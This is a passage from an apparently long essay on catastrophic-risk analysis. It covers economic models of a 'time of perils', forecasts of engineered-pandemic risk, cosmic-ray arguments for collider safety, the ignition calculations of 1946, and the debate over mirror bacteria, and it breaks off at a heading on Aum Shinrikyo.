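People who are already rich value safety more, relative to other things. This is an economic reason to expect the hazard rate to fall, which the points above do not provide.

In *Life and Growth* (2016), the economist Charles Jones modeled a society that divides its research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. Extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, but they have to be alive to enjoy any of it. So if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, a growing society shifts its effort toward saving lives.

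The standard measure of this is *γ*, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in their main example. If one unit is the level of consumption at which life is barely worth living, then at *γ* = 1.5 someone who consumes four units would give up about two years' worth of consumption for another year of life, and someone who consumes sixteen units would give up about six.

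Their model combines this with danger from technology. Let *A* now stand for the most that people could consume with their technology, and let *x* be the share of it they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky activities. The yearly hazard rate is

*h* = *k* × *A*<sup>*α*</sup> × *x*<sup>*β*</sup>

where *k* is a constant, *α* sets how fast the danger grows with technology, and *β* sets how much sacrifices reduce it. In their example *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the danger doubles. If they keep consuming only what they did before, *x* falls by half, which cuts the danger to a quarter of the higher level. They end up with half the original risk without having become any poorer.

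A planner who weighs consumption against survival will at first sacrifice no consumption for safety, because people are poor and extra consumption is very valuable to them. The hazard rate then rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety, and the hazard rate begins to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have claimed to find one in pollution. Here it would produce a *time of perils*, a limited period of unusually high risk followed by lasting low risk.

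Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve by treating 1949 as its first year and setting the present risk at 0.1 percent a year, a figure taken from an earlier report on climate change. They choose the other values so that risk peaks about 25 years from now. With these values, the chance of avoiding catastrophe from today onward is about 65 percent, and jumping ahead by ten years would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

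Risk falls much more slowly than the phrase "time of perils" might suggest. With their values, it rises by 2 percent a year before the peak but declines by only 0.4 percent a year in the long run, so more than nine-tenths of the remaining danger comes after the peak. The share of possible consumption that people keep for themselves also shrinks, by 1.2 percent a year in the long run, until they give up nearly all their possible consumption for safety. They still grow richer, because technology improves faster than the share shrinks. It is hard to say whether any real society would accept this.

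### The assumptions behind the curve

The chance of lasting survival is above zero only if *γ* is greater than 1. At 1 or below, extra consumption stays so attractive that even an ideal planner never cuts the risk fast enough for lasting survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that put *γ* above 1, but Clancy assumes in his model that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, which means *γ* is exactly 1. The studies also describe people at today's incomes, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the results to people who may be hundreds of times richer.

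*β* also has to be larger than *α*, so that better technology makes it possible to reduce danger without consuming less. If it isn't, people can avoid catastrophe only by reducing their consumption to nothing. Thorstad, the philosopher who criticized Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, questions this kind of assumption in *High risk, low reward*, using asteroids as an example. No amount of extra labor will stop a large asteroid with present technology, so people would need to learn how to deflect it. Ord and others advise against that research because the same technique could steer an asteroid toward the earth, so safety research can itself open a new domain of risk.

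Thorstad was writing about an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020. He objected that it treated consumption as the source of danger, when most people who fear engineered pandemics blame the growth of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model resolves this objection, and it partly does, because technology raises the hazard rate directly in it. But people in the model can still make themselves safer by consuming less, and it's unclear how much less anyone would have to consume to make a published laboratory method safe.

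The assumption of good policy is probably the weakest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that a single planner balances costs and benefits for everyone, but no such planner exists. Protection from global catastrophe benefits every country whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. On Bostrom's hypothesis, the world is vulnerable partly because it has no reliable way to solve such problems, and the model excludes them by assuming a single planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could cancel or even reverse the benefit of faster growth.

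There is some evidence that richer societies spend more on safety. Clancy reports Jones's findings that health has taken a growing share of research and of total spending, and also cites a sharp rise since 1970 in what American firms pay to comply with major health, safety and environmental rules. These trends fit the theory. But people who buy medical care get most of the benefit themselves, so the trends are weak evidence that countries will pay for protection they have to share with the rest of the world.

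In the model, acceleration also speeds up everything at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can go wrong otherwise with an example in which institutions and protective tools improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of the pace of research, and reduce danger in proportion to 1/*t*<sup>2</sup>, where *t* is time. If technology increases danger in proportion to the square root of *t*, the total hazard is finite and people may survive forever. If technology speeds up so that it increases danger in proportion to *t*<sup>1.5</sup>, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Whether acceleration helps therefore depends on whether it also speeds up the defenses.

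### Risk that comes with each discovery

Bostrom's urn describes transition risk, because the danger comes from drawing a ball. Jones's 2016 paper includes a similar model, in which each new technology carries a small chance of killing everyone, and he compares it to Russian roulette.

In this model, stopping experiments improves the chance of survival, but slowing them down does not. If people run ten experiments that each have a 1 percent chance of ending the world, they have about a 90 percent chance of surviving, whether they take ten years or a hundred. If they stop after five, the chance is about 95 percent. Jones found that when *γ* is above 1, it is best for a society to stop at some level of technology.

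Slowing down helps if experiments are more dangerous when many take place at once, for example because inspectors can't keep up. It can do harm if one safety measure covers many experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention testing sewage for new pathogens, which costs about the same however many laboratories are working. Safety equipment, by contrast, is needed in every laboratory. They conclude that speed has an ambiguous effect on transition risk, but describe their treatment of that risk as far from thorough.

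In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, the safest rate can be finite if danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experimentation. Knowing that the safest rate is above zero does not tell us whether the world is now growing faster or slower than that, so 2PM goes too far when it takes the paper to mean that slowing down usually increases the danger.

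*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a still newer version, dated 5 January 2026. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, similarly summarizes the result as showing that faster development can lower total risk when standing still is unsafe. Gan notes that the model treats technology as one-dimensional and studies only how fast it advances. The model leaves out the possibility that a government could fund vaccines faster than methods for engineering pathogens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this could reduce risk more than changing the overall pace.

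### What a dangerous future is worth

Many people who think existential risk is high also think that reducing it is overwhelmingly important, because humanity could have an enormous future. Thorstad argues that the first belief weakens the second. If catastrophe is likely in every century, humanity's future will probably be short, so there is less to gain by protecting it.

Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and let *r* be the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity gets through the present century with probability 1 − *r*, through the next one as well with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Adding up the value of all these centuries gives

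*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only 4*v*. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth 999*v*.

In the same model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v*, or ten years of human life, whatever the original risk was. When *r* is higher, the cut removes more risk but leaves less of a future to protect, and the two effects cancel exactly. This undermines the claim that such work is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty, though the work is still important, since ten years of life for everyone on earth is a great deal.

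The answer changes completely if the danger is temporary. With one century at 20 percent and 0.1 percent per century ever after, the future is worth

0.8*v* + 0.8 × 999*v* = 800*v*

This is two hundred times the earlier figure, although the risk in the present century is the same. People who believe that risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value therefore need to assume a time of perils. Thorstad shows that this period must also be short if risk stays at 20 percent throughout. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16*v* if the period lasts two centuries, but only about 0.4*v* if it lasts twenty, because humanity would probably not survive to the end of it.

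Thorstad finds the arguments for a short time of perils inconclusive. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who made the phrase famous, hoped that humanity would become wiser, and Ord shares that hope. Thorstad replies that neither explains why wisdom should grow enough to reduce risk many times over. He calculates that even complete political unity would give a country with 5 percent of the world's population at most twenty times as much reason to care about global risk, because it would then act for everyone instead of a twentieth of humanity.

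Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and eruptions, but Ord estimates the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, out of a total of 1 in 6. A group that could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably also get it to Mars.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments available, though not good enough. But the curve shows that the length of the perilous period matters less than his table suggests. If risk starts at 20 percent a century and the yearly rate then falls by 0.4 percent a year, as it eventually does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, risk would take well over a thousand years to reach 0.1 percent a century. Yet humanity would have about a 57 percent chance of never suffering the catastrophe, compared with an 11 percent chance of getting through ten centuries at a constant 20 percent.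 A slow decline in risk is enough to make the future very valuable, provided the decline starts soon and never stops.

People who calculate risk from the survival record use the years humanity has survived to try to estimate a constant *r*. Thorstad instead takes someone else's *r* and works out what the future would be worth if that risk never changed, so his argument gives no reason to think that present danger is low. The discovery effect could also change his result in either direction. If later inventions raised the risk from 20 to 40 percent after this century, the future would be worth only 2*v*, while protective discoveries could make it worth hundreds of times more.

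### The price of a year of science

Clancy asks whether a year of research is worth having if it makes people richer and healthier but also brings forward the date when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. This is a narrower question than the growth theorists ask.

He gives a simple version first. Suppose a parent could pause science for a year, which would delay the danger by a year. After the danger begins, everyone has an extra chance *d* of dying from it each year. Without the pause, the parent's child and grandchild each face one more dangerous year, so the cost is 2*d* lifetimes. The benefits of science arrive slowly, and only the grandchild enjoys them. A year of science raises later incomes by about 0.25 percent, which Clancy counts as a 0.125 percent gain in lifetime well-being. It also lengthens life by about 0.26 percent. Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives

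2*d* = 0.125% + 0.26%

so the break-even *d* is about 0.2 percent a year. In his fuller models it is between 0.12 and 0.15 percent.

In a world of eight billion people, 0.12 percent is nearly ten million deaths a year, about as many people as died because of COVID-19 in 2021, by one estimate that Clancy cites. Leaving aside the end of civilization, new biological dangers would have to cause a disaster on that scale every year to outweigh the benefits science has had in the past.

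Clancy compares this threshold with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together about 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half specialists in various risks. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in groups of their own kind, and then debated with the other kind before revising them. Many spent dozens of hours on it. These were their median final answers on engineered pandemics:

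| Chance that an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

The experts' answers imply a yearly risk of about 0.18 percent before 2030, 0.35 percent from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05 percent after that. This looks like a time of perils, but Clancy warns that the evidence is weak. Only 14 of the experts specialized in biosecurity, and most of the changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. Some may have expected artificial intelligence to transform the world before 2100, which would make a later pandemic seem less likely for reasons unrelated to biology.

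After adjusting for this and making assumptions about how many people each pandemic would kill, Clancy estimates that the danger begins around 2037. From then on, the superforecasters' answers imply extra deaths each year equal to about 0.002 percent of the population, and the experts' answers imply about 0.04 percent. The experts' figure would mean some three million deaths in an average year, a third of the break-even level. On either group's forecasts, faster science prevents more deaths than it causes, as long as civilization survives.

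### Extinction and the disagreement among forecasters

The possibility of extinction makes the result much less clear. The experts' answers imply a 0.0228 percent yearly chance that an engineered pathogen kills everyone, while the superforecasters' answers imply about 0.0002 percent. Clancy puts the difference at a factor of 140, compared with 20 for ordinary deaths.

With the experts' figures, faster science is harmful in one version of his model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present human welfare. Even the pessimistic future in Thorstad's calculation, worth 4*v*, exceeds that threshold, since it equals 400 years. With the superforecasters' figures, scaling the threshold proportionally, it would be at least 14,000 years. A future worth 4*v* is far below that, but one worth 800*v*, or 80,000 years, is above it.

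Someone who expects a long future need not want slower science. In Clancy's basic model, research brings forward the start of the danger but not its end, so an extra year of science adds a dangerous year. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk, faster progress brings both forward and shortens the time between them. Someone who values the future at 800*v* because research will eventually make it safe can't also assume that research doesn't affect when that happens. Clancy accepts this, and says that if science can eventually moderate the danger, we may want to speed up science to spend less time at risk.

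The forecasts are harder to judge. Clancy regards them as the best available and leans toward the superforecasters. But superforecasters have shown their skill on short-term questions, and nobody has a comparable record for events decades away. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, checked the forecasts on questions that had already been resolved. It found no clear difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts, and both groups had underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. These results give little reason to prefer either group's view of 2100, but some reason to be careful with any forecast that assumes the tools of biology will improve slowly.

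Clancy also considers whether it is too late to prevent the danger. New science often takes many years to become usable technology, so researchers may have already published much of the science behind a danger that appears around 2037. A general pause would then give up the benefits of new research without delaying the danger.

This argument is strongest if people lacked a scientific principle. If they already know the principle but lack the skill to use it, new research could still make the method easier and so bring the danger sooner. Pausing research that simplifies such methods might then delay the danger, even if pausing the rest of biology would not.

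## Whether nature has already made the dangerous experiments

A pause on research is worthwhile only if the research would otherwise open a dangerous domain. People sometimes reply that research can't do this, because anything easily possible would have happened by now. Frisch's mistake about uranium ore shows how this reasoning can fail. The argument is much stronger in the more careful version that physicists have used to judge the safety of particle accelerators.

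### Cosmic rays and the vacuum

Accelerators collide particles at nearly the speed of light. The most extreme fear about them is that a collision could trigger vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if it isn't, a violent enough disturbance might start a bubble of the lower-energy state. The bubble would grow at nearly the speed of light, and the particles that make up living things could not exist inside it in their present form.

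In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether future accelerators could start such a bubble, and looked for natural collisions to compare them with. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the atmosphere with energies of up to about 10<sup>11</sup> GeV (a GeV is a billion electron volts). Most of that energy only carries the debris forward. When a particle of energy *E* hits a proton at rest, the energy available for making anything new is about

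√(2*Em*)

where *m* is the energy equivalent of the proton's mass, about 0.94 GeV. For the most energetic cosmic rays this comes to some 430,000 GeV. Engineers designed the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, to reach 14,000.

That comparison covers the LHC, but Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that accelerators later this century might reach higher energies than any collision in the atmosphere. He and Rees therefore counted much rarer events in space, in which two cosmic rays collide head-on and nearly all their energy is available. They estimated that about 100,000 such collisions, at 10<sup>11</sup> GeV or more, had occurred in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. A bubble that started anywhere in that region would already have reached us.

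Their estimate didn't settle what happens when large nuclei collide. In 1999 the director of Brookhaven National Laboratory commissioned a safety review of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which the lab was preparing to open. RHIC smashes gold nuclei together. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues updated a later calculation by Hut and found that about 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions between iron nuclei had occurred in our past light cone. They expected RHIC to produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years.

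If *N* natural trials have caused no disaster, the chance of one per trial is unlikely to be much above 1/*N*, so the chance in *n* further trials is unlikely to be much above *n*/*N*. Here that is

(2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) / 10<sup>47</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup>

Gold and similarly heavy nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Collisions between two of them are therefore about ten billion times rarer than collisions between two iron nuclei, which weakens the bound to 2 × 10<sup>−26</sup>. Jaffe and colleagues had no direct measurements of such heavy nuclei at the highest energies, so they had to extrapolate, but their estimate could be wrong by many powers of ten without making the result worrying.

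A natural collision has to match the experiment in how densely it concentrates energy, because energy packed into a very small space could trigger something new. Total energy is a poor measure of the danger, since a bat hitting a fastball involves far more of it than any particle collision physicists produce.

### Fast debris and slow debris

The public alarm about RHIC was mostly about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history of the collider disputes, the alarm seems to have begun when the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned strangelets while trying to calm fears about black holes. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but reporters took up the subject. Wilczek later co-wrote the Brookhaven review with three others.

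A dangerous strangelet would absorb nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. This could happen only if strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, even very small lumps of it lasted, a collider could make one, and it had a negative charge, since a positive one would repel nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. They also looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10<sup>28</sup> times at energies like those of an older Brookhaven machine, without converting the Moon into strange matter.

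But in these natural collisions, a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so any strangelet it creates flies onward and may break up before it slows down enough to absorb anything. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space, where some of the debris would be slow. Dust clouds would sweep up any lasting strangelets, new stars would form from the clouds, and the strangelets would convert the stars into strange matter in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which puts a strict limit on how often this can happen.

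Both bounds have gaps. The bound from the Moon fails if strangelets form only from gold nuclei, only at RHIC's energies or above, and only at rest. Strangelets could also escape the bound from stars if they last longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but decay before they reach a star. Jaffe and colleagues regarded these as assumptions chosen to escape the evidence. They added that a gap in a bound does not make strangelets any likelier, and they based their conclusion mainly on theory.

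CERN's physicists faced the same problem with black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the earth. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was due to record about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions, so cosmic rays have already carried out the equivalent of roughly 100,000 LHC programs on the earth, about a billion on the sun, and about 10<sup>31</sup> on all the stars in the visible universe.

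The ordinary theory of gravity implies that the LHC can't make black holes. Some theories with extra dimensions allow tiny ones, but physicists expect these to evaporate immediately by a process called Hawking radiation. Since nobody has observed Hawking radiation directly, Ellis and colleagues also considered what would happen if black holes were stable. Electrically charged ones would stop inside the earth or the sun however fast they were moving, and billions would have built up there by now. Neutral ones might pass straight through the earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. If such black holes grew quickly, they would have destroyed those stars long before the ages astronomers observe. In theories where they grow slowly, the earth would last for billions of years.

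This argument is much better than pointing to the earth's survival, because it relies on places where the debris does stop. The LHC has since run for more than a decade. That run tests slow debris directly, but it couldn't yet have revealed a black hole that takes centuries to grow.

### Who would have seen the disaster

Planets and stars other than our own are also useful because people would be alive to notice if they vanished. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and that many stars are more than twice as old. Vacuum decay is the exception, because a bubble moving at the speed of light would destroy any observers at the moment they could first see it. Nobody could therefore have recorded it if one of the collisions Hut and Rees counted had triggered vacuum decay.

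Tegmark and Bostrom answered by using the earth's late formation to set a limit of one catastrophe per billion years. They took the Brookhaven review to suggest that natural triggers are at least a thousand times as common as artificial ones, so they put the risk from accelerators below 10<sup>−12</sup> a year.

Adrian Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that the date of the earth's formation is usually no evidence about such risks. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to survive its first five billion years as one that formed early. Late formation matters only if a disaster would also stop planets from forming in the same region afterwards. He is right about asteroids and black holes, but vacuum decay would ruin a region permanently, so the argument seems to hold in the one case where it is needed. Kent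 also noted that the factor of a thousand depends on assumptions about strangelets. Under the most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven analysis supports a factor of only ten.

If Thomas is right that survivors can treat their survival as ordinary evidence, the correction wasn't needed. In any case, Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes, because their limit on natural events applies to an experiment only if nature also performs it.

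### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

A safety report gives the chance of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound, and write *P*(*X* | *A*) for the chance of *X* if *A* is true. Then

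*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The total is

10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>

This is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

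An error rate of one in a thousand is at the low end of an estimate cited by Ord and colleagues, that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Dar and his coauthors took about thirty steps to reach their limit of two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the cosmic-ray argument ignored selection effects.

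Theories, like calculations, can be wrong. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recalls that Wilczek had theoretical reasons to think present-day accelerators could not make black holes, but advances in string theory later undermined those reasons. Very small probabilities are therefore hard to use. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the CERN review, spoke of a chance below 10<sup>−40</sup> that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough for the difference between 10<sup>−40</sup> and 10<sup>−20</sup> to affect a decision.

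Ord and colleagues imagined limiting the LHC's risk to 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people. If the safety report's argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the LHC would meet this limit only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and called for more analysis before CERN relied on the report.

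Their formula is correct, but 0.15 percent looks far too high for the LHC. Even if the reasoning about white dwarfs is mistaken, a disaster would still require dangerous black holes to exist, fail to evaporate, stay neutral and grow quickly. If the chance of all this were one in a billion, the expected number of deaths would fall to less than a thousandth of one person. Nobody can calculate that chance either, so the disagreement depends on how strange physicists think the world might be. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent argued that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the whole planet is at stake, and suggested that a separate team should always look for flaws in the case for safety.

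Several independent arguments help more than one argument with a more extreme number. Ord and colleagues praise the black-hole analysis behind the CERN review for this, because its claims about evaporation, charge and dense stars each cover the case where the one before is wrong. Repeating a calculation also helps. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) independently put the number of cosmic rays striking the earth at 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, about twice the CERN figure, a small difference given the margin of 100,000.

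### A thousand particles at once

Cosmic rays collide only one or two at a time, so their collisions may not have produced the most dangerous conditions. If present theory holds far beyond the energies physicists have tested, the field associated with the Higgs boson could drop to a lower-energy state, and the vacuum would decay. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that triggering this would take about a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons. His central estimate of their total energy is about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram weight by one meter. But two colliding particles almost never turn their energy into that arrangement, however high their energy.

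Strumia concludes that cosmic-ray collisions are safe, and the same reasoning covers accelerators that collide particles in pairs. It also implies that the long cosmic-ray record is very little evidence about the safety of a machine built to assemble a thousand such particles, because collisions of that kind have never occurred. He speculates about how a futuristic collider might do this, but no such machine is in prospect.

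For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues asked 105 physicists how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably make the vacuum decay, assuming that it can decay at all. Twenty replied. Eleven saw no chance, and four of these argued that decay would have happened already, either in the hot early universe or in the billions of years since. Five others put the chance at 90 percent or more, reasoning that such technology could do anything the laws of physics allow.

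Strumia's paper weakens the point about the early universe. The heat then could have supplied enough energy for decay, but by his account it also raised the barrier between the two states, so decay remained extremely slow. The survey doesn't settle the matter, because so few people replied and some may have leaned toward reassuring answers. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 percent, but five answers of at least 90 percent among twenty would make the average at least 22.5 percent, even if the other fifteen were zero. They stress that none of this concerns existing or planned machines.

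### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might heat the surrounding air in turn, until the reaction had spread around the world. The Manhattan Project had to judge this danger without a natural precedent, because no known natural event had heated a large volume of air to the temperature of a nuclear explosion. Cosmic rays hit nitrogen nuclei much harder than a bomb does, but they strike only a few at a time, in cold air.

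So physicists had to rely on calculation. Hans Bethe soon judged ignition to be extremely unlikely, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full case in a Los Alamos report of August 1946. At each temperature, they compared how fast fusing nitrogen would release energy with how fast the hot gas would radiate it away. The reaction could spread only if it released energy faster than the gas lost it. Even when they deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts, the loss was always larger.

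The margin shrank as the air got hotter. At about 100 billion degrees, the energy loss was only 1.6 times the energy gain. No bomb then planned could bring enough air to that temperature, and the report identified another form of energy loss that would widen the margin. Later tests of much larger bombs confirmed the report's conclusion, but it depended on reactions that nobody had measured well, and the report recommended further work.

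Weapons physicists later got a similar prediction wrong. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen. Ord and colleagues recount that the designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. The yield was about two to four times the prediction, an error larger than the ignition calculation's margin of 1.6. The comparison is loose because that calculation was deliberately pessimistic, but such a small margin is reliable only if physicists have thought of every important reaction. A natural precedent doesn't depend on this, because any reactions they overlooked take place in it too.

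### Mirror life

Biologists now face a danger without a natural precedent, the possible creation of mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

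Evolution is very unlikely to have produced a mirror organism from existing life. The parts of a cell have to fit together, so a cell that reversed only some of them would stop working. It would have to reverse nearly all of them at once, but evolution works through small changes, each of which has to leave the organism alive. Mirror life could also have arisen separately when life began, but nobody has found any trace of it.

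Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror organisms because of the risks. The 38 authors included immunologists, ecologists, specialists in plant disease and two Nobel laureates. Immune systems recognize many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape much of the immunity of people, animals and plants. The predators that control ordinary bacteria might also be unable to eat them. According to McCarty and Moorhouse's account of the accompanying 300-page technical report, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, such organisms could spread around the world, cause fatal infections in humans and drive vulnerable species to extinction.

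Mirror life is still closed off because scientists know the principle but have no workable method. An article in Think Global Health estimated that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years and quotes the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak as saying that it is "probably quite some ways off". Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had worked toward mirror cells herself, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list the remaining steps and that none depended on a breakthrough that might never come.

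The warning came late partly because different people each knew only part of the problem. Experts in immunology and ecology had thought of mirror cells as science fiction. Adamala knew they were plausible but had assumed that the immune system would somehow detect them.

The warning's biggest weakness is that all the evidence is indirect, since nobody has a mirror organism to test. Mirror bacteria might starve, because they could not digest most of what other organisms are made of. But some simple nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and many ordinary bacteria can live on them, so starvation is far from certain. Even a mirror organism that grew slowly in the wild might be dangerous if nothing killed it. Biologists can safely test parts of the argument by exposing immune cells to nonliving mirror molecules, and the results would be more useful than further debate about the worst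 case.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a 2026 feature, reports that many researchers who had attended a National Science Foundation meeting on the subject about five years before the warning had since reversed their position. The evidence is still as uncertain as the title suggests. These researchers have held panels, written essays and helped to found a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. So far they are mostly trying to persuade colleagues and officials while there is still time. Little would be lost at present by not building the organism, but stopping all the work that leads toward it would mean giving up more. Mirror molecules, for example, are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Von Neumann's point that useful and dangerous techniques are hard to separate applies here too.

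### Random trials and directed search

The absence of past mirror plagues is no more reassuring than the absence of explosions in uranium mines. Nielsen uses ice-nine to illustrate how random processes can miss what someone with enough knowledge could find. Ice-nine is a form of water in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that is solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. People have argued that nothing like it can exist, because it would have formed by chance long ago and frozen the oceans. Nielsen grants that this is reasonable up to a point, but water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion would try only a minute fraction of them. Someone who understood water deeply could go straight to the arrangements that looked promising.

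There are 20 standard amino acids, so a protein 100 amino acids long has 20<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, or about 10<sup>130</sup>. Suppose that one in 10<sup>60</sup> of these were catastrophic, and that random processes had tried 10<sup>50</sup> sequences. The chance that any of those trials had produced a catastrophic protein would be about one in ten billion, yet 10<sup>70</sup> catastrophic sequences would be possible, and someone who knew how to search for them might find one. A long and safe natural record would therefore show that catastrophic proteins are rare among random ones, but it would give little assurance about a designer, who needs to find only one.

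The proportion in this example is made up and could just as well be zero. Nielsen does not claim that ice-nine or anything like it is likely. People also search imperfectly, because they can explore only what their theories and tools let them reach.

### Applying the argument to a new danger

Someone who says that a disaster would have happened by now should be able to say whether nature has produced the same conditions often enough, and in places where people would have seen the disaster.

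| Feared disaster | Did the same conditions arise? | How often? | Would anyone have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing black holes from a collider | Yes, including debris that stops, in very dense stars | Very often over the life of each star | Yes, the stars would be gone |
| Vacuum decay from two colliding particles | Yes, at far higher energies | About 100,000 times at the highest energies | No, so the case also depends on how survivors should reason |
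| Vacuum decay from many particles brought together | No known case | Never, as far as anyone knows | No |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | No | Never before 1945 | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | No known case | Never, as far as anyone knows | Probably, if they had spread |

A "no" in the second column means that researchers have to judge the experiment's safety from calculations or from tests of its parts, either of which could be wrong. It does not suggest that the experiment is dangerous.

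The natural record is only partly reassuring about engineered pathogens. New viruses and bacteria arise constantly, and people notice when they kill on a large scale, so the record is good evidence that ordinary mutation rarely produces anything that could end civilization. But natural selection favors strains that spread well, whether or not they kill their hosts. A designer could aim for combinations of traits that give no such advantage, and natural epidemics would have tested very few of those.

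## What failed attempts show about present risk

Some people have tried to spread disease on purpose, and nearly all of those who hoped to kill large numbers failed. Their failure is reassuring only if whatever stopped them would also stop people today, so it matters why it happened. The case researchers know best is that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

### Aum Shinrikyo

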